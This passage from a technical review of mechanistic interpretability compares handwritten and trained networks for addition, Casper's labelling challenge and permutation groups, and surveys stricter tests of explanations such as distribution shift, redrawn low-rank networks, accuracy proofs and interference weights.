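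Ahn and colleagues proved that attention weights of the form constructed by hand for in-context regression minimise the training loss on suitable data. Without such a proof, a handwritten network could be correct on every input and still have weights far from any point where training would stop.

### Handwritten and trained adders

Handwritten and trained networks that do addition can also be compared by size. Papailiopoulos maintains AdderBoard, a public contest to build the smallest transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. It ranks handwritten and trained networks separately. By spring 2026, the smallest handwritten entry had 10 parameters and the smallest trained entry had 62. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) describes a trained network with 57 parameters, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a five-parameter network that an AI research agent had designed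 by October. Both networks got all 10,010 test sums right.

These parameter counts leave out much of the method, which is in the architecture. A number used in several places is counted once, and fixed formulas for the positions of the digits aren't counted. Papailiopoulos says handwritten adders can be smaller than trained ones because gradient descent doesn't have to be able to find them.

The five-parameter adder gets its carries only from the digits it has already written, so it has to start with the lowest digit. The sum of the two input digits at the previous position, minus the digit written there, is 9 or 10 if there was a carry and 0 or −1 if there was not, so one threshold is enough to recover the carry. For 8 + 7, the network writes 5, and 15 − 5 = 10, so it carries 1.

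This rule works equally well for a carry that runs through many positions, but sums with such carries are hard to learn because they are rare. An incoming carry passes through a position only if the two digits there add up to 9, which happens one time in ten. Five given positions in a row therefore all add up to 9 in only one of every 100,000 random sums. A network that gets these sums wrong has almost the same training loss as a perfect one. Zarechnev had to add many sums with long carries to the training data and phase them out on a fixed schedule. About one run in ten succeeded before this change, and all three runs he tried afterwards did.

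Zarechnev estimated that a trained adder needed 1.43 times as many parameters as a handwritten one. He based this on handwritten adders of 36 to 40 parameters, and the ratio is more than 11 for the five-parameter design. He attributes part of the overhead to soft carry thresholds, which take more parameters to approximate than a sharp switch. The trained adder was not wholly independent of handwritten ones, because he took one of its parts from a handwritten design. He also repeatedly looked at the trained weights to decide what to remove next. When he cut the adder from 67 parameters to 57 by using one matrix for three jobs, training produced what he describes as a qualitatively different solution.

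Larger trained adders resemble one another more. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) reports on 46 small transformers trained on sums and differences of up to 13 digits, of which 29 were more than 99.99% accurate. All the accurate ones used the same basic algorithm, although different heads carried out its steps. They write the answer from left to right, so they have to work out each carry before they write the lower digits. In 457 + 542, for example, each pair of digits adds up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether a carry comes from the far right. The transformers track this uncertainty and reduce it step by step as they consider more digits. The threshold rule in the previous example would not work for them, because it reads each carry from a lower digit that they have not written yet.

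## Competing explanations of one trained network

Researchers sometimes give different explanations of the same trained network, and rebuilding the network by hand from each one might help decide between them. Two such disagreements began in 2023, one about a transformer trained for a public challenge and the other about small networks that combine permutations.

### A challenge with an invented rule

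In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Stephen Casper argued that interpretability researchers too often chose networks they already expected they could explain. He had therefore invented a labelling rule, trained a transformer on it, and asked others to recover the rule from the weights. The transformer takes two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and outputs 0 or 1. It has one attention layer with eight heads, and then a layer of 1,024 units.

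Casper's rule calculates a total, starting from 0:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If y < 133 − x and the total is below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if the total is negative, and 1 otherwise.

The third step makes nearby values of x behave very differently. If each x is a row and y runs along it, three rows look like this:

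| Row | Labels |
|---|---|
| x = 38 | 1 up to y = 52, then 0 up to 60, then 1 |
| x = 40 | 0 up to y = 64, then 1 |
| x = 42 | 0 up to y = 62, then 1 up to 77, then 0 |

Casper trained the transformer on half of the 12,769 pairs. It labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. The remaining errors, about 180, are near the curved boundaries set by the first two steps.

### Two filters or a cutoff for each row

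In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) concluded that the transformer had mostly memorised its training pairs in a compressed form and labelled the others by interpolating from nearby ones. When they fixed each head's attention at its average, the answer stayed the same for 92.9% of pairs. With attention fixed, the vector that reaches the 1,024 units is a constant plus one part that depends on x and one that depends on y. Only two directions in this vector, which they called filters, seemed to matter. The transformer answers 1 if both filters are above their thresholds. Applied to the original transformer's activations, this rule recovered 97.4% of the transformer's labels.

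They also replaced activations with ones from other pairs wherever their explanation implied that the answer should not change, and about 94% of the labels stayed the same. They reproduced 91.5% of the original network's labels using only the fixed-attention filters, which amount to four lists of 114 numbers. They read those numbers off the learned weights, so this is closer to a compressed copy than to a rebuild.

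Casper accepted the solution "with an asterisk", because he had asked for the labelling rule but Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had argued that nobody could feasibly extract it. He thought the result counted against the hope that trained networks generally contain tidy programs. He also wanted to know why the transformer handled the irregular rows so well but made errors at the curved boundaries.

Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, proposed a more orderly algorithm in which the transformer learns, for each x, the values of y at which the label changes, and compares y with these cutoffs. The label changes at most twice in each row, so two cutoffs are always enough. He suggested that the errors occur near boundaries because the transformer has learned only an approximate value for y.

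### A rebuild that was better than the original

Goldstein tested this idea over a hackathon weekend by using a program to set a transformer's weights. His version has two attention heads, which copy the cutoffs for x and the value of y to the final position. Of its 26 units, 24 calculate either ReLU(y − cutoff) or ReLU(cutoff − y), and the other two handle the rows with a single label.

Goldstein's original plan labelled some pairs wrongly. In row 42, for example, the right answer at y = 62 is 0. The unit that supports 0 below the first cutoff outputs 62.5 − 62 = 0.5, but the unit that supports 1 below the second cutoff outputs 77.5 − 62 = 15.5. With equal weights, the answer would be 1. Goldstein solved this by giving a weight of 1,000 to units for stretches that reach the edge of the grid and 10 to units for stretches between two cutoffs. The totals are then 500 for 0 and 155 for 1.

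With this change, the rebuild labelled all 12,769 pairs correctly. It therefore matches Casper's rule but doesn't reproduce the trained transformer's roughly 180 errors. Goldstein had calculated the cutoffs from the published rule, so the rebuild shows that row cutoffs are sufficient for the task. Any correct program would agree with the trained transformer on 98.6% of pairs, however the transformer works. For the same reason, the extra weights for edge stretches fix a gap in his account of the task but aren't evidence that the transformer has anything similar.

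Goldstein compared the insides of the two networks by training a linear classifier on the activations after the attention layer to predict each network's own answers. It got 85.2% right for the original but only 75.5% for the rebuild. When he changed some signs so that every unit received cutoff − y, the rebuild's figure rose to 84.0%. He made this change after seeing the mismatch, and he didn't know whether the original combined x and y that way. He also added random noise to the rebuild's value for y, which produced errors near the boundaries, but only some resembled the original's. He became slightly less confident in his explanation, which he had already described as probably at least partly wrong.

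A later analysis of the learned weights gave him better evidence. He picked four of the 1,024 units, set the rest of the layer to zero, and removed the path that bypasses it. The sum of the four units' effects on the answer gave the same label as the full transformer in 98.7% of cases. One unit favours 1 along whole rows, one favours 1 towards the right, and the other two favour 0 towards the left and the right. Because these units were learned, their agreement is evidence about the transformer, unlike the rebuild's perfect score. However, he chose the four deliberately, and they did badly on rows with two changes.

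He also found a pattern in the attention that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had expected to be mostly noise. Letting one head vary while the other seven stayed at their averages raised agreement with the original from 92.9% to 97.1%, and letting two vary raised it to 98.9%. He suspected these heads carry the value of y.

The two accounts overlap. Each filter adds a number for x to a number for y and compares the sum with a threshold, which is equivalent to a cutoff in each row if the number for y rises or falls steadily as y increases. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed that larger values of y tended to push one of their filters up. Requiring two such filters to be above their thresholds can produce rows 40 and 42, but not row 38, where the zeros are in the middle. The transformer's labels on rows like 38, and especially its errors there, would therefore be better evidence about which account is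 right than another overall percentage.

Goldstein himself suggested a compromise in which the transformer learns the row patterns but finds the cutoffs by interpolation. He admitted that he may have built a plausible algorithm that the transformer doesn't use.

### Combining permutations

The other dispute was about networks that learn group operations. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, including one, the identity, that changes nothing. Examples are addition modulo p and the six permutations of three objects: the identity, three swaps and two rotations.

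The order of permutations matters, and ab means b followed by a. For example, let a be the rotation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and let b swap 1 and 2. Then ab sends 1 to 3, because b sends 1 to 2 and a sends 2 to 3. It leaves 2 in place and sends 3 to 1, so it swaps 1 and 3. The disputed networks learned the same task for five objects, which have 120 permutations and 14,400 ordered pairs of permutations. They had a single hidden layer of ReLU units.

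Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained these networks with representation theory, which replaces the members of a group with matrices that combine in the same way. For example, the six permutations of three objects correspond to the rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle, so each can be written as a 2 by 2 matrix. In their account, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and gives each possible answer c a score equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ undoes c. In the triangle example, this matrix is the identity when c is the right answer, and its trace is 2. For any other c it is a reflection, with trace 0, or a rotation by 120 degrees, with trace −1, so the right answer always scores highest. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the method becomes the Clock.

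Each group has a few basic representations. In their main network, which handled permutations of five objects, two representations accounted for almost all of the variation in the input weights. One records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the standard representation, moves five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The traces for these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. When the researchers replaced the relevant parts of the hidden activations with the exact matrix entries for ab, the loss fell by 70%.

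Like the fitted polynomials in modular addition, that substitution supplied the product directly and so didn't test how the network calculates it.

### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network but reached a different conclusion. They found that each unit's input weights sort permutations into cosets. A coset is the set you get by combining every member of a subgroup with the same fixed permutation. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the two permutations of 1, 2 and 3 that leave 3 in place. The permutations in a coset of this subgroup either all send 3 to the same place or all send the same number to 3, depending on the order of combination.

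A unit can use cosets to check whether ab sends 1 to 3. The numbers 1, 2 and 3 are given the values 2, 0 and −2. The unit's input from a is the value of the number that a sends to 3, and its input from b is minus the value of the number b sends 1 to. In the example, a sends 2 to 3 and b sends 1 to 2, so both inputs are 0. The inputs cancel exactly when ab sends 1 to 3, so if the unit is active, every answer that sends 1 to 3 must be wrong. ReLU turns negative sums into 0, but a unit with the opposite signs is active in those cases. Checking all nine combinations of start and end positions leaves only the right answer.

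Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. For more than 99.2% of the units, sorting by the cosets of some subgroup reduced the variation, usually to almost nothing. Removing the units that didn't fit this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-object networks.

They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts how many cosets the right answer and each candidate share. They pointed out that the two accounts can't be equivalent, because the group of permutations of five objects has 156 subgroups but far fewer basic representations.

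### Interventions that fitted both accounts

Stander's team then changed their networks in ways chosen to test the coset account, and the results matched their predictions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to 128 networks that added modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the group of integers modulo 53 has no subgroups except itself and the identity, so those networks can't be using the coset method.

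| Change | Accuracy, permutations of five objects | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Flip the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Flip the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

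Every change had a similar effect on both groups. Stander and colleagues had considered the absolute-value result especially strong evidence, because the loss also fell, which the representation account didn't predict. Wu and colleagues explain the fall without cosets. ReLU(t) equals t/2 + |t|/2, and in their account the t/2 terms cancel when the network sums its units. Replacing ReLU(t) with |t| therefore doubles the terms that remain, which makes an already accurate network more confident and so lowers its loss. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results support it only weakly.

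### Corners of a triangle

Wu and colleagues found a structure that the other two teams had missed and that fits both teams' observations. For three objects, it is easiest to picture as the corners of a triangle, which each permutation rearranges. If the sides have length 4, the corners' positions along a direction parallel to one side are 2, 0 and −2, the values in the coset example above.

Their formula has one unit for each ordered pair of corners, which makes nine units. All nine use the same direction, and their output weights follow from the same corners. Up to scale, a unit that checks for "1 goes to 3" subtracts its activation from the score of every answer that sends 1 to 3 and adds half its activation to all the others. For the a and b above, three units are active, with activations of 2, 4 and 2, and the final scores are as follows:

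| Possible answer | Score from the corner formula | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 and 3 (correct) | 4 | 2 |
| Identity | 1 | 0 |
| Rotation 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | −2 | −1 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | −2 | −1 |
| Rotation 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | −2 | 0 |

The traces account for 80% of the variation in the corner scores. Someone who fitted traces to a network built from the corner formula could easily mistake the other 20% for noise, although it follows exactly from the formula. Some of the 15% that the traces leave unexplained in the trained network may be structure of the same kind.

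The other 35 pairs of permutations give the same six scores in a different order, and the right answer always scores 4, so checking one pair is enough to check all 36.

The corner formula explains what both earlier teams saw. The matrices that move the corners form a representation, and the weights are constant on cosets because several permutations send a given corner to the same place. Wu and colleagues proved that a single set of input weights has both properties exactly when it has their form. Their account also describes how the units fit together. The representation account hadn't explained how ReLU units combine the two matrices, and the coset account hadn't specified the values for each coset or the output weights.

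It also explained a puzzling result in *A Toy Model of Universality*, where networks learned the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. The standard representation needs five points and at least 25 units, while the other needs ten points and at least 100.

### Accuracy guarantees from each account

Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by writing idealised weights from each and using them to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the original network. The original must be right whenever the idealised network scores the right answer ahead of the others by more than the greatest possible difference between the two networks.

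They did this for 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The coset account gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network. The corner account's guaranteed minimum averaged 50.4%, and was at least 95% for 45 of the networks. Computing it took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair.

This favours the corner account, but the zeros don't refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything that account leaves open, and they say some of their assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams described.

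The corner account, by contrast, didn't fit 45 of the 100 networks. In some, the direction varied between units, and in others, some pairs of points had no unit. For the 55 networks it did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%. It didn't fit 78% of the networks for another group, the even permutations of five objects.

Wu's team also replaced weights in the original networks that fitted the account with the idealised ones. When they replaced all the weights, the loss was lower than the original network's in every case. As with the fitted waves in modular addition, they had extracted the points and directions from each network's weights, so this tests the form of the explanation but not its ability to predict a particular network.

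### Many readings of one small network

Wu's team could reconcile the two earlier accounts because each was incomplete. Méloux and colleagues instead looked for complete explanations that conflict with each other. In their exclusive-or network, they found 85 working sub-networks with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or roughly 45,000 explanations in total.

In the handwritten exclusive-or network that counts and cancels, unit h1 counts the inputs that are 1, unit h2 is 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the output is h1 − 2 × h2. To read the units as logic gates, someone has to decide which activations count as true. There are six ways to do this for h1 and two for h2, and eight of the twelve combinations are consistent with the output.

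In one reading, h1 is true when it is 1 or 2, which means "at least one input is 1", and h2 then rules out the case where two inputs are 1. In another, h1 is true only when it is exactly 1, so it already gives the final answer and h2 has no role. Programs written from these readings would give the same outputs.

An intervention can separate these two readings. If we take h1 from the input (0, 1) and h2 from (1, 1), both are 1. The first reading then predicts an output of 0, and the second predicts 1. The network outputs 0 after the final ReLU. But when Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their trained network, both passed the intervention tests perfectly.

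The count of explanations comes from one tiny network with four possible inputs. A task with more inputs would rule out more interpretations of any given unit, but larger networks also have more units to interpret, so the number of explanations would not necessarily fall.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Philosophers of science often accept several explanations of one thing when the explanations answer different questions or simplify it in different ways. The permutation dispute fits this description fairly well, since matrices and cosets turned out to be two ways of describing the same weights. The conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found remain, because they held both the question and the kind of simplification fixed. The explanations they found conflict over which algorithm the network runs or where in the network it runs.

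One might also ask only that an explanation help predict or control the network's behaviour. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn took a similar view of Casper's challenge. They didn't consider it a failure to miss the labelling rule, because they didn't expect that knowing it would improve their predictions of the transformer. Casper agreed that missing the rule wasn't a setback for interpretability in general, but he thought it weakened the hope of learning new facts about the world from what a network has learned.

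*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) is stricter, requiring a mechanistic explanation to describe what really happens in the network. It distinguishes this from a rule of thumb, which may help with prediction but have little basis in reality. By that standard, conflicting explanations can't all be right just because they pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues discuss adding stricter criteria or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of check. The permutation networks support using several kinds, since the coset account passed every intervention but left out much of what is needed for a working set of weights.

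## Tests stricter than an average score

Most of the scores so far are averages over inputs similar to the training data, and an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose a rebuild agrees with the original network on 99% of familiar inputs but only 60% of unfamiliar ones, and one test input in a hundred is unfamiliar. The average is still 98.6%. The wrong explanation can even get the higher average. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes cases in which the circuit with the higher faithfulness score behaves worse on held-out inputs. Stricter tests include scoring unfamiliar inputs separately, drawing new networks from the explanation, proving a minimum accuracy, and measuring the effect of the weights that the explanation leaves out.

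### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) simplified small transformers and compared the simplified versions with the originals on unfamiliar inputs. Their main transformers had two layers and predicted the next closing bracket in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 levels deep. After "( [ { } ]", for example, the answer is ")".

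The first attention layer seemed to work out how deeply nested each position was. The second then looked back for the most recent unmatched bracket at the current depth. The researchers simplified only the second layer, in one of three ways:

- They kept only a few directions of the vectors that the layer compares (its keys and queries), choosing the directions in which the vectors vary most.
- They sorted these vectors into clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.
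- They put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings, then counted how often the simplified transformer made the same prediction as the original.

A simplified version that kept only four directions agreed almost perfectly with the original on arrangements of opening and closing brackets that had occurred in training. On new arrangements it disagreed with the original much more often, although the original was still nearly always right. Another simplified version, which put all the attention on one position, matched the original on new arrangements. On strings with deeper nesting, however, it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the original's accuracy.

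The reduced vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and to lose finer distinctions. In the example above, a layer that can't tell depth 1 from depth 3 might attend to "{" instead of "(" and predict "}". In a string with only two levels, the same confusion wouldn't cause an error. A version with eight directions made many of the same mistakes as the original at familiar depths, but it failed in some cases at depths 11 and 12 where the original succeeded.

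Friedman and colleagues saw a similar gap in larger transformers that predicted the next character of Java functions. They simplified one attention head at a time, keeping 16 of its 64 directions, and counted only characters that the original model predicted correctly. One head seems to copy words from earlier in the function. With that head simplified, agreement on repeated words was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for programming languages not in the training data. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on the nearby text. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference.

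This kind of test only reveals failures on inputs someone thinks to try. A researcher who had tried new arrangements but not deeper nesting would have approved the version with all its attention on one position. The gaps might shrink if the directions came from a wider range of data, but Friedman's team doubted that this would close them completely, because a feature can vary little and still matter on new inputs. Their simplified versions were compressed copies of learned weights, but a handwritten rebuild is also a simplification. The handwritten curve detectors' weakness on colours and textures is a similar gap.

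*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to another kind of explanation, circuits in GPT-2, which it tests on variants of the task of completing a sentence with the right name. One circuit, found on sentences about two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 on a variant with filler text and −0.62 on sentences about three people. But this circuit was already poor on the two-person sentences, where a circuit found on another variant scored 0.42, so the search method may explain the low scores as much as the change of input does.

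*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a way to repair explanations based on sparse autoencoders and similar dictionaries. When the inputs change, for example to another language, the network uses different directions in its activations. The method realigns the dictionary to those directions, and it worked at least as well as retraining the dictionary on the new data. It needs activations from the new inputs, so it can't be used to predict that an explanation will fail before those inputs are available.

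### Drawing new networks from a description

Some explanations describe a network's weights only statistically. They are common in neuroscience, where researchers train recurrent networks on tasks like those they give to animals. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, set out the theory for networks whose connections have low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, the weight from unit j to unit i is

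m(i) × n(j) / N

where N is the number of units. Each unit contributes to one shared signal in proportion to its n and receives that signal in proportion to its m. A rank-two network has two shared signals. A few numbers therefore describe each unit: its m and n for each signal, and its weights from the inputs and to the output. The theory treats units as random draws from one or more populations. Each population is a multivariate Gaussian, which specifies the average of each number and how the numbers vary together.

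In 2022, members of the same group used this idea to test descriptions of trained networks:

1. Train a low-rank network on a task.
2. Fit one population, or a mixture of several, to the numbers that describe its units.
3. Draw a new set of units at random from the fitted distribution.
4. Connect them by the same rule and test the new network on the task.

In one task, each unit was described by seven numbers, so a network of 512 units took 3,584 numbers to describe. A seven-dimensional Gaussian has only 35 parameters (seven averages and 28 variances and covariances), and a mixture of two such Gaussians has 71.

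The new network reuses none of the trained units. Only the 35 or 71 numbers carry over, so if the network performs the task, they must contain what the task requires. The researchers also drew ten networks from a description, so that the result would not depend on one lucky set of weights. If these networks fail, the trained weights contain some structure that the description leaves out, even if its averages are all correct.

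One population was enough for the simpler tasks, but two tasks needed more. In the first, the network had to judge whichever of two signals a cue indicated and ignore the other. In the second, it had to report whether two stimuli separated by a delay were the same. One network trained on this matching task had populations of 3,050 and 1,046 units.

The cue task needs several populations because of gain, which is how much a unit's activation changes when its input changes slightly. A strong input pushes a unit towards its maximum activation and so lowers its gain. In the equations of Beiran and colleagues, each population contributes to the network's sensitivity to a signal by

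share of the units × covariance with the signal × average gain

Suppose half the units carry signal A and the other half carry signal B, each with a covariance of 2. If a cue sets the first group's gain to 0.9 and the second group's to 0.1, the network's sensitivity is 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. A single population fitted to all the units has the correct average covariance of 1 with each signal. But it has only one average gain, so a cue that weakens B weakens A equally, and a network drawn from it can't switch between the signals. Higher-rank networks drawn from a single population did not perform the cue task accurately either, even after the researchers trained the fitted distribution further.

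Rebuilding a network that performs the task means little if the description has too many populations. Beiran and colleagues proved that a low-rank network with enough populations can approximate any dynamics with as many variables as the network's rank. A mixture with one population for every unit would copy the trained weights. For the matching task, the researchers also trained the fitted distribution further before drawing from it, so they tested an adjusted description. The populations can also differ between networks. With other training settings, a network learned the cue task with three working populations and a fourth that took no part.

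A network can also fail the test even if its task doesn't need several populations. In networks with unrestricted connections, the researchers redrew only the changes that training had made to the random starting weights. This worked less well when the starting weights were large, because the learned changes were then correlated with them and redrawing destroyed the correlation.

Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, give some theoretical support for treating units as random draws. They show that in very large trained networks, the input to each unit behaves like an independent sample from one distribution. This distribution is Gaussian if training leaves the recurrent connections random, and becomes non-Gaussian as training restructures them. The theory suggests that a single Gaussian is the riskiest choice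 where training has changed the connections most, although it concerns the units' activity and they did not redraw any networks.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

Drawn networks still have to be tested on a sample of inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used an explanation of a small transformer to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Wu's team later used their method to compare explanations of permutation networks.

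The transformer has one attention head and no feedforward layer. It receives four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. According to the explanation, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Across 151 trained transformers, a number received on average about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. When the head attended fully to a number, that number's logit was about 21.7 higher than the others.

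If the input is 5, 10, 20, 21, these averages give 21 about 77% of the attention and 20 about 23%, which puts the logit for 21 ahead by about 12. If the input is 20, 20, 20, 21, they give 53% to 21 and 47% to the three 20s together, and the lead is only about 1.5.

The simplest proof runs the transformer on all 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding, and quickly becomes impossible as the inputs get longer. A shorter proof uses the explanation to avoid checking each input and assumes the worst about everything the explanation doesn't cover. Gross and colleagues compare this to an ablation that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. The guaranteed accuracy therefore never exceeds the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, though a wrong explanation lowers the guarantee.

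Suppose some unexplained weights could add 2.5 to the logit of a wrong answer. That is enough to overturn a correct answer's lead of 1.5, though not a lead of 12. The proof would have to count the input 20, 20, 20, 21 as a possible mistake, even if the transformer gets it right.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies. Some of them gave these average results:

| What the proof uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
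|---|---|---|
| Nothing; runs every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| The separate paths through the transformer | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also how attention depends on the size of a number | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, but with worst cases added separately | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers. Because of how attention averages its inputs, correct answers on these guarantee correct answers on the rest.

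The last two rows differ because adding separate worst cases can produce a combination that never happens. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's score when the largest number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, and another part does the opposite. Together they always add 0, but a proof that treats them separately must add their worst cases, giving −20. A researcher who knows that both parts depend on the same number can combine them before calculating the worst case. A step like this doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of calculation.

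Small errors can add up in the same way. The transformer's table of attention scores is the product of several matrices. One simple pattern in the table, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the whole table with this pattern causes little error. Replacing each matrix with its own strongest pattern also causes only small errors, but in the worst case they combine into an error far larger than the real one, which makes the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice.

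They also found that proofs of the same kind and length generally gave higher guarantees for transformers in which the main pattern was more dominant, so a more faithful explanation gives a better bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) values the method for assessing accuracy and simplicity together. But as with the coset account of permutation networks, a low guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false.

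### Units as rectangles under a curve

Feedforward layers are harder to handle in a short proof. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies the feedforward layer of transformers that add modulo 59 by the Pizza method. Zhong's team had checked what such a layer does by trying every input, but had not explained how its ReLU units produce the result.

Yip's team found the pattern that He's team later reported for addition modulo 23, with output phases twice the input phases and spread fairly evenly around the circle. They showed that the sum over the units at each frequency then approximates an integral over the phase φ:

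∫ ReLU(cos(πk(m + n)/p + φ)) × cos(2πkq/p + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2πk(m + n − q)/p)

The right-hand side is the wave that Gromov's formula produces. On the left, each unit contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. For m = n = q = 0, the exact area is 0.667. Eight equal rectangles with evenly spaced phases, starting at φ = 0, give 0.785, and sixteen give 0.693.

In the main transformer the researchers studied, which has 512 units and four main frequencies, the real error was 3% to 5% of the average size of the integral. They proved a limit on this error without running any inputs, using the fact that the curve's slope never exceeds 2, which limits how wrong each rectangle can be. This gave bounds of 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% gives some information, but these are more than ten times the real error for most frequencies. They are loose mainly because the proof adds up the rectangles'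 possible errors, while the real errors partly cancel. The bounds limit the error in the layer's output but don't guarantee any level of accuracy.

Of 151 transformers trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit. For 82% of the individual frequencies in these 100 transformers, all the measured errors were below 10%. For those frequencies, the median bound on the integral was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

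Writing a new proof for every network is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to build a proof from a crosscoder, a dictionary that reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. The proof keeps only the strongest dictionary item at each unit and counts the others as error. In a language model trained on simple stories, the strongest item supplied only 30% of the total on average. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction loss by 20%. The resulting bounds were informative for single feedforward layers but not for the whole model.

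*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses automatic verification tools to find circuits in image networks that provably agree with the full network across a continuous region of inputs. The circuit and the full network can still differ outside that region, whereas the proofs by Gross and colleagues cover every input the transformer can receive.

### Measuring the omitted weights

Yip and colleagues also found that a part of the network that looked like noise has a function. Their transformers should have produced the Pizza pattern of logits, but the Pizza expression accounted for only 86% of the variation, compared with 98% for the Clock expression. The difference came from a weaker wave in most units, at twice the unit's main frequency. This wave raises the right answer's score when m and n are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza method is weak. The wave would have been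 easy to overlook because the main frequency accounted for more than 96% of the variation in most units' inputs.

Turner, Wu and Batson studied omitted weights more systematically in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, 2026). They examined a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its feedforward layer with a transcoder and calculated virtual weights. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one readable item on another, such as the current token's effect on the score of a possible next token. It is the product of all the matrices between the two items. The transformer has about 331 million virtual weights.

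Many virtual weights are side effects of squeezing thousands of tokens into vectors of 256 numbers. Suppose a network has to store three tokens in two dimensions, and each token should raise only its own score. The network does best by pointing the three vectors 120° apart. Each token then has a virtual weight of 1 on itself and of cos 120°, or −0.5, on each of the others. These six negative weights exist only because the network lacks a third dimension, although they make the tokens look as if they suppress one another. Researchers call such side effects interference weights when they are useless or harmful.

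To find them, Turner, Wu and Batson measured two things. A weight's effectiveness is how much the output probabilities change when they remove it. Its helpfulness is how much the loss rises, which is negative if the weight was doing harm. In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the token "IN" should lead to "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to a next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other parts of the network outweigh it, so it has little effect, and that effect is harmful. In a ranking by effectiveness, "E" comes second and "utions" is far down the list.

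Helpful and harmful virtual weights occurred at every size, so a researcher can't copy only the large ones into a rebuild and dismiss the small ones as noise. Effectiveness was a much better guide to which weights to keep. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, while removing the smallest 70% or 85% did far more damage. The vast majority of the most effective weights were helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed together in the middle range.

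That still leaves too many weights to explain. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 48% were helpful on average. The researchers estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take about 8 million virtual weights (2.4% of them), and keeping 99% would take 45 million (13.6%). Both figures exceed the transformer's parameter count. The researchers suspect that a better choice of readable items would need fewer weights. One alternative is to train transformers with most of their weights held at zero. However, the researchers cite a replication by Drori in which the resulting circuits were small and readable but could be unfaithful to the network.

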